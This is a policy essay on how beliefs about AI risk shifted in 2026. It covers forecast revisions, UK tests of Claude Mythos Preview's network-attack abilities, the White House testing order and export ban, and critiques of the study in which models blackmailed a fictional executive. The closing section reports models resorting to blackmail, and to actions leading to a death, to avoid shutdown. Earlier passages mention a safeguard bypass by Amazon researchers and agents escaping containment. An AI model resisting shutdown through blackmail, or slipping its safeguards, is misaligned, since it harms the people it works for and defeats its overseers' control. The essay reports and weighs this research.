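| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that a company would do better with it alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forecast dates are directly comparable only when they are for the same milestone. The later forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

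The AI 2027 forecasters at first became less alarmed, and by November 2025 they had moved their forecast dates back by two to four years because of events and improvements to their model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

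The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about automated coding, despite its flaws, and shortened their estimates of the trend's doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgment, which was not based on a measurement, makes the date about six months earlier on its own. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They said it was unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

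The largest revision followed a METR study of Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by then. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the METR study was the biggest single reason. They also called for an industry-wide pause.

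It is unclear how much weight others should give this estimate. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Skeptics therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

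The study also brought members of one camp closer together. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the automated coder were more than two years apart, but by November they agreed on 2027 for a harder milestone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also fears catastrophe, reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the study had moved many people toward shorter timelines.

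### The Normal Technology authors a year later

On the same day as that forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published an update from the other camp, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced a new research organization and called AI a transformative technology whose capabilities would keep improving quickly, but still argued that human and organizational change would set the pace of its effects. Their chart of opinion has one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking those bottlenecks seriously. They place AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in the same corner as some of the industry's harshest critics, and themselves high on both axes.

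Their clearest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it. In the 2025 statement, they said they seldom discussed it because better technical design could not remove the outside bottlenecks, but that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In 2026 they put measuring progress toward it first on their research agenda. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiment, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

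Views have shifted on what deserves study, but there is little sign that they have shifted on what limits AI. The two camps' policies have probably grown further apart, since one now wants a pause and the other wants institutional reform and a society better able to withstand AI's harms. But they now agree on what to measure. Kapoor and colleagues have already said why it would matter if AI agents began to produce research that skeptical reviewers accept.

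### Commentators who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, had argued for a year and a half that AI models' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

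A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but argues that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because companies care about whatever makes a model better and can test whether a change does so. Patel also cites METR's study and Anthropic's report that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

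In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintained that present models lack basic learning abilities, but no longer believed that this weakness would hold back AI research. Someone can accept an opponent's conclusion while keeping the claim they once used against it, which may make such a change easier to admit in public.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a slower change. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that skeptical colleagues 20 years ago would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved major mathematical problems. He holds to that standard and says both have happened. He complains that others respond to each new achievement by denying that they ever doubted it and naming a harder one.

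Some people who saw the same evidence reached different views. In a discussion on November 27, recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They attributed the difference to disagreement over whether better AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thought there was not enough evidence that it could.

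They agreed that a probability of either 20 or 50 percent was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a treaty. In odds, 20 and 50 percent differ by a factor of four. The groups in the 2023 forecasting project had differed by a factor of about 200, though on a different question, the probability of catastrophe by 2100. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development, so people who disagree fairly little about probability can still disagree widely about policy.

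These cases show that evidence can lead informed people to publicly change their minds, but not how often this happens, because someone who reads METR's study and is unmoved has little reason to write an essay about it. None of these people speaks for a coalition opposed to regulation, and they mostly revised forecasts.

### How much evidence policy should wait for

Aaronson's complaint is one side of an older dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

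In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, as they were for the tobacco industry. The available evidence is also lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study measurable, familiar harms than diffuse or unprecedented ones. A high standard of proof therefore causes regulators to overlook some risks systematically. They proposed that regulation begin by producing evidence, through measures such as registering models and requiring developers to document them.

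They were answering earlier appeals for evidence-based policy. The best-known statement of that position came a few months later, when Bommasani and colleagues (2025) published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They argued that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should generate evidence, through testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. One paper warns against premature rules and the other against endless delay, but both recommend much the same first steps.

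A simple calculation shows what remains in dispute. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a serious harm is on its way. It would cost society 100, and a rule costing 15 would prevent it. Acting now has an expected gain of 30 − 15 = 15. The alternative is to wait for a decisive study and adopt the rule only if the danger is real. That gains 85 in the dangerous case, unless the harm arrives before the study does. If q is the chance of that, given that the danger is real, the expected gain from waiting is

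0.3 × (1 − q) × 85

Waiting is better than acting now only if q is below about 41 percent. Two people who agree on the size of the risk and the cost of the rule can therefore still disagree about waiting if one expects a warning and the other does not.

All three leaders of the California working group co-wrote the *Science* article, as did Narayanan, and Bommasani had helped write the California report. The agreement among these documents is therefore less impressive than if separate groups had reached it.

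### If-then commitments

Settling the response before anyone knows the result can limit the argument about waiting. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed promises of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y in place", with the developer delaying the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to secure the model against theft and misuse before releasing it.

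Such a commitment should appeal to a skeptic, who expects the condition never to be met. The median skeptic in the 2023 forecasting project gave a 1 percent chance that evaluators would find dangerous autonomous abilities by 2030. For that person, the expected burden of a rule that applies only if they do is 1 percent of its full burden. People worried about AI get a response they consider necessary if those abilities are found. Writing the condition down also makes it harder to replace with a more demanding one later.

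But someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The developer and an outside reviewer could look at the same private data and disagree about whether the condition had been met. A threshold based on a registered trial, such as a set gap in success between novices with and without AI, would be harder to dispute, though it would cover a narrower danger.

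### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about why it is a good one. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. They recommend it where a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They were writing about the divide between people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI. Both groups might support limits on military AI, the first to protect civilians now and the second to avoid losing control of far more capable systems later.

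The two sides support the policy half of the joint statement for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team wants developers to disclose what they are doing because a company might secretly automate its research, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that transparency is useful whether or not that happens. Supporters of SB 53 also did not have to agree on the probability of catastrophe.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may rest on a principle too vague to require anything of anyone, such as "responsible AI". SB 53 avoids this by specifying what companies must publish and report. The joint statement is less consistently specific, since "AIs must not make important decisions" leaves open which decisions are important. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that a hasty agreement can cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy.

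They also warn that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out where their agreement ends. The joint statement began to show this weakness within a year. Its authors had all expected strong AGI no earlier than 2029, and their shared policies suited that timeline. By November 2026, the *AI 2027* team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that view, disclosure and audits were still worthwhile but no longer nearly enough.

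## Claude Mythos Preview and the Trump administration's turn to testing

The officials who took office with Donald Trump in January 2025 were among the most powerful opponents AI regulation has had. On his first day, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had told developers to run safety tests and share the results with the government. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Yet in June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for government testing. If technical evidence caused this change, it is the most consequential case so far of opponents learning from a test of AI capabilities.

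Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collects other remarks from before the change. Investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, described a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to capture regulators. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

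### What testers found in April and May

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave access to roughly 50 companies through a program called Project Glasswing, so that those responsible for important software and infrastructure could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic therefore decided who could check its own alarming claim, and a skeptic could suspect that it wanted to impress investors and customers.

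The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an independent check within about a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment.

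The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

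Three successes in ten may look unreliable, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is much less likely on a monitored network. How alarming the result should be therefore depends on how many important networks lack close monitoring, which the test did not measure.

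In May the institute reported tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same two simulations. The May figures in the table come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Reported | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Company network: 3 of 10 attempts. Industrial simulation: not completed |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Company network: 6 of 10. Industrial simulation: 3 of 10 |

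The rise from three successes to six on the company network could easily be chance. The first success on the industrial simulation is a clearer sign of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the newer rate, capabilities would grow almost sixfold in a year rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

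The May tests used the same simulations as before, so they did not show how the model would do against a well-defended network. In April the institute had described tests on hardened and monitored networks as future work. Officials making their decisions in May and June had only the spring's public tests and whatever their own agencies had learned.

### First reactions to Mythos Preview

Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing but conceded that the cyber threat might be real. The two statements are compatible, since a company can profit from a true warning. His concession was about what a model can do, which is a secondary belief, the kind that the advocacy coalition framework predicts opponents will change first.

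OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar accusation on the Core Memory podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so his remark is weak evidence about Mythos Preview. OpenAI's conduct soon afterward suggests that it took the underlying danger seriously. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, and OpenAI at first released it only through a program for trusted partners. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) reported in May that OpenAI also supported the voluntary testing the White House was planning.

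Some observers with no model to sell, including the software developer Simon Willison, treated the British test as confirmation of Anthropic's claims. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) gives more importance to Drew Breunig's observation that the model kept doing better as the testers spent more on running it. Defenders would then have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. This is an argument for giving defenders wide access to such models, but Anthropic and the White House took the same abilities as a reason to limit access.

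Albergotti (2026), a milder skeptic, accepted the test results but expected modest consequences. In *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, he compares the model to a better tool for cutting bicycle locks in a city where many bicycles have no lock. Thefts would increase only marginally because there were already plenty of easy targets. The British test cannot refute this, since it measured what the model could do, not how much crime would increase.

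### The testing agreements and the postponed signing

By early May the White House was preparing to change its policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a formal government role in vetting new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends military networks, was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

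On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had signed similar ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under Biden, and had since renegotiated them to suit the new administration, MeriTalk reported. The Trump administration had thus expanded an arrangement it inherited. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that the agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. A version without safeguards lets testers measure what the model can do, not just how well the developer has restricted it.

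Officials disagreed about how much further to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly criticized the idea. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to run the tests, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. The resulting draft order would have let developers voluntarily submit models up to 90 days before release.

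Trump was to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still advised Trump. That week he attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose voluntary testing. On the morning of the ceremony, he called Trump to warn against the order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI, made similar calls, Kahn reports. The White House called off the event about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on their way. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

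Sacks reportedly objected that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, slow releases, and be easy for a later administration to make mandatory. None of this contradicts the earlier admission that the threat might be real. Whether a future president would abuse a testing program is a political forecast that no result from Mythos could settle.

The objection about delay was easier to examine. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) supports the order but accepts that a participating company would release its models later than a company that stayed out. It cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, or about two if each took 30.

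### The order of June 2

Twelve days after the canceled ceremony, Trump signed the order without one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, and the government helps choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Its testing provisions may not be interpreted as authorizing compulsory licensing.

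Pompilio (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order's text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted the ban on licensing from the leaked draft, so it was not a late concession to Sacks. The main difference was the reduction from 90 days to 30, after which Sacks reportedly dropped his objection.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's judgment that the executive order was the AI industry's "latest victory" over heavier oversight. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* describes it as a defeat for opponents of regulation. According to the article, they had argued that models would never be powerful enough to threaten national security, and Mythos proved them wrong.

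In a social media post, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). An official who believes government should leave AI developers alone can support a voluntary security service for them without giving up that belief.

### The action against Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 was only for selected Glasswing partners and had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national use either model. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users'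 nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

The ban was based on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, adds that officials had consulted the NSA and believed they had "proof".

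Anthropic disputed what the finding proved. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same code. If so, Amazon would probably have obtained this result whether or not Fable 5 gave users dangerous new abilities, so the likelihood ratio on that question was close to 1. The finding was better evidence that users could get around the safeguards. An official might reasonably have worried that if researchers could find one gap within days, attackers would find a worse one.

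Some outside experts shared Anthropic's view of the result. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized a letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the government to reverse the ban. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that the requests supported ordinary defensive work. The signers had professional reasons to want such tools, and many had presumably not read Amazon's report. Still, people who work to stop cyberattacks thought the government had overreacted to a sign of danger.

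The administration was the worried party in this dispute, and it eventually accepted some reassurance. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26, Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

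The tests may have persuaded officials, but the settlement also involved bargaining. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, quick reports of misuse, computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how the company had addressed the concern about foreign access. Officials could have lifted the ban because the model now seemed safer, because the government had obtained these promises, or because the ban was unpopular with the people it was meant to protect.

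### What happened after the summer

The White House met its August deadline for the voluntary testing framework but kept the document secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework came only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Those breaches may have given officials a second reason to worry, though the order had set the deadline before they occurred.

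In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected technology companies, but generally not to smaller developers or those that publish their models openly. Groups that want different rules could agree on this request because none of them knew what was in the framework.

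On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with AI companies. At the event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He had taken a similar position in Paris 19 months earlier.

### Which beliefs changed and which did not

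The clearest change is in a secondary belief. In 2025, leading officials commonly treated warnings about dangerous AI capabilities as exaggeration or strategy. In the June order, the administration accepted that advanced models create new national security problems, and it acted accordingly by using Mythos to search for flaws and restricting who else could have it. It is harder to know how many officials changed their private estimates, because most public information about the internal debate comes from anonymous sources.

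Officials also changed their minds, at least in public, about testing models before release. Such testing had been part of the approach they dismantled, but by June they had adopted a version of it. Their view of this policy instrument was also a secondary belief, and it changed only within limits. The tests had to be voluntary, brief and mostly about cyberattacks.

There is little sign that the policy core belief changed. The administration still opposed general regulation of AI developers and was still trying, separately, to override state laws. The ban on foreign users of Fable 5 is not clear evidence of a change, because someone can oppose regulating an industry and still think the government should keep powerful technology away from China. The Trump coalition had included people with both views from the start.

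The administration's actions changed more than its officials' beliefs did. Within ten days of signing an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, it used export controls to force a model off the market. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, and OpenAI complied. A company could conclude from these events that testing was not voluntary in practice, whatever officials believed about regulation.

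The change among Trump's allies is weaker evidence of learning. Transformer notes that Senator Ted Cruz, long dismissive of AI risks, began urging Congress to address catastrophic risk, and that the industry's super PAC began to endorse regulation. But it explains these changes by saying that Trump's supporters have to follow his position. If that is right, they would probably reverse themselves if he did. This explanation also fits badly with Transformer's larger claim that the capabilities of the models mattered more than anything their opponents could do.

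### Rival explanations

If evidence about Mythos caused the turn, officials should have acted soon after seeing it, focused on the ability Mythos demonstrated, and treated equally capable models alike. They did the first two. Reports of a change appeared within a month of the announcement, after the administration had spent 15 months moving in the opposite direction. The order's testing provisions cover cyber capabilities but not biology, although people worried about AI had long asked for tests of both. Platformer attributed the change to Mythos, though its writer discloses that a fiancé works at Anthropic.

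National security agencies might have wanted a larger role regardless of Mythos. If so, planning should have begun before the model appeared, and the resulting system should give the agencies control, secrecy and early access. There is some support for each prediction. In Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, one of two sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by government had been in the works before Mythos. The final order put the NSA in charge of the threshold and classified the measurements. But the agencies went all of 2025 without getting such an order. Mythos probably gave them an argument that economic officials could no longer easily dismiss, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

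Public opinion may have made it easier for Trump to return to the order, but it does not explain the order's contents well. Voters were worried about jobs, children's mental health and data centers, and a president responding mainly to them would have had reason to address those subjects and publicize the result. Trump instead signed a technical cyber order without a ceremony, and his staff kept the framework secret. The timing also weakens the explanation. The White House had already begun planning by mid-May, when Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters sent a letter demanding mandatory tests. A poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored testing came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, and appeared the day after the postponed ceremony.

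The administration was also in a fight with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, they would probably have treated it worse than equally capable competitors, and to some extent they did. Kahn noted that the government had scrutinized the growth of Anthropic's access program more closely than OpenAI's, even though GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. In June, the government gave Anthropic a binding order but sent OpenAI a request. However, Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the problem, so they had less time to negotiate. The feud also cannot explain why CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, or why officials were trying to help agencies get around the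 Pentagon's ban to use Mythos.

Staff changes explain the reversals best. Sacks left his White House job less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the most prominent internal opponent of testing was gone when the evidence arrived. If so, policy should depend on who can reach the president. Trump stopped the order after Sacks phoned him and signed it once Sacks had accepted a shorter review. Nobody could have determined from the British test results whether a review needed 30 days or 90.

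The evidence probably determined when the administration acted and why it focused on cyberattacks, while personal influence and rivalry between agencies did more to determine the order's terms. That resembles the framework's prediction about policy brokers. Bessent, who reportedly took the risk seriously and wanted the order signed, only had to find a version that Sacks would stop fighting, not convince him that AI companies needed regulation.

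### Critics of the order

Many critics thought the order was too weak for the danger it acknowledged. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the administration had cut the staff of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The order makes that agency partly responsible for designing the tests. It also doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than the 30 days, or if the testers think a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

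The president may not have had the power to do much more by executive order. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues that existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing developers to submit models, so mandatory testing would need an act of Congress. But the government already had export powers that allowed a harsher step than testing, and it used them to impose the Fable 5 ban. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the White House would respond to an AI threat in haste and go too far, and the ban came before the new process was ready.

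Other critics thought the government and a few companies were gaining too much power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limiting access strengthens the largest developers, leaves everyone else dependent on them, and gives officials a way to discipline companies they dislike. It favors putting the effort into repairing software and strengthening defenses instead. The article cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that openly available models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable model could become openly available between October 2026 and January 2027.

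A six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, which was the purpose of Glasswing and of the order's clearinghouse. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. Its argument is stronger against a permanent system, especially one run by an administration that was also cutting the cyber defense budget.

The secrecy of the tests also limits how much the two coalitions can learn from them. Under the framework, opponents should learn when they can examine each other's data and methods, but almost nobody outside government and a few companies can do that with a classified threshold. Both skeptics and people worried about AI have to trust the NSA on whether a model has crossed it, even when the result contradicts their view. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*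 (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes.

It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centers do not depend on AI developers for money and already have staff who can work with classified material. But they depend on the government, so they would offer less reassurance to people who suspect that officials use safety reviews to punish companies.

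## The blackmail study and other results each side read differently

The hacking tests that influenced the Trump administration measured what a model can do. Other tests measure propensity, or what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. The best-known result comes from a 2025 Anthropic study in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. People worried about AI cite the study as an early warning, and critics call it contrived. There seems to be no survey of both camps from before and after the study, so the evidence that it failed to bring them closer comes from their members' public statements.

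### The staged company

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the card's description of one test. Testers gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. PC Gamer put that figure in the headline of *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*.

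Anthropic followed this in June with a larger study, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, of 16 models from several developers. Before companies gave AI agents more freedom, the researchers wanted to know whether the agents might harm the companies using them, as a disloyal employee might. In the main scenario, an agent with a business goal and access to company email learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down, and that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody tells the agent to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed the threats to the agent and its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

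In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the models took actions that led to his death when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goal.

Anthropic's researchers stated the main limits themselves. They had seen no such behavior in real use. They had deliberately limited the models' options to failing at the goal or doing harm. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have made the affair look like something the agent was supposed to use. The system card had noted that Claude Opus 4 preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision makers, when the scenario allowed them.

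### Sacks on the 200 prompts

David Sacks has argued that Anthropic engineered the blackmail result through more than 200 prompts and that nothing like it has happened in actual use. Both objections are about evidence and have some force.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the researchers tried 200 versions of the story and only the last produced any blackmail. A 96 percent rate in that version would average out to 0.48 percent across all 200. The true average was probably higher, since people who revise a prompt usually approach the result they want gradually. But neither number estimates how often an AI agent would blackmail someone in a real office, because the story and its drafts are not a random sample of offices. The study shows that the behavior is possible under pressure, and quoting 96 percent as a forecast misuses it.

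The lack of real cases is harder to interpret. If agents had been in n situations like Kyle's without blackmailing anyone, the highest rate p that would be reasonably compatible with that record comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand such situations without a known case of blackmail would make a rate above about 0.3 percent unlikely. But nobody knows how many such situations there have been. In 2025 the number may have been close to zero, because few businesses let an agent read everyone's email, act alone and find out that somebody planned to replace it. Blackmail victims also have a reason to keep quiet.

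### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed critique, *Lessons from a Chimp*, which examines research on "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which later confirmed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and write that they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

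They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with another chimpanzee, Nim, and recorded every session and counted what Nim did. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly begged for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

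Summerfield and colleagues criticize studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributing intentions to models without good grounds. On the blackmail study, they note that Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which doesn't show that he wants to hurt anyone. They think the result is weak evidence of what models would do in a less contrived setting.

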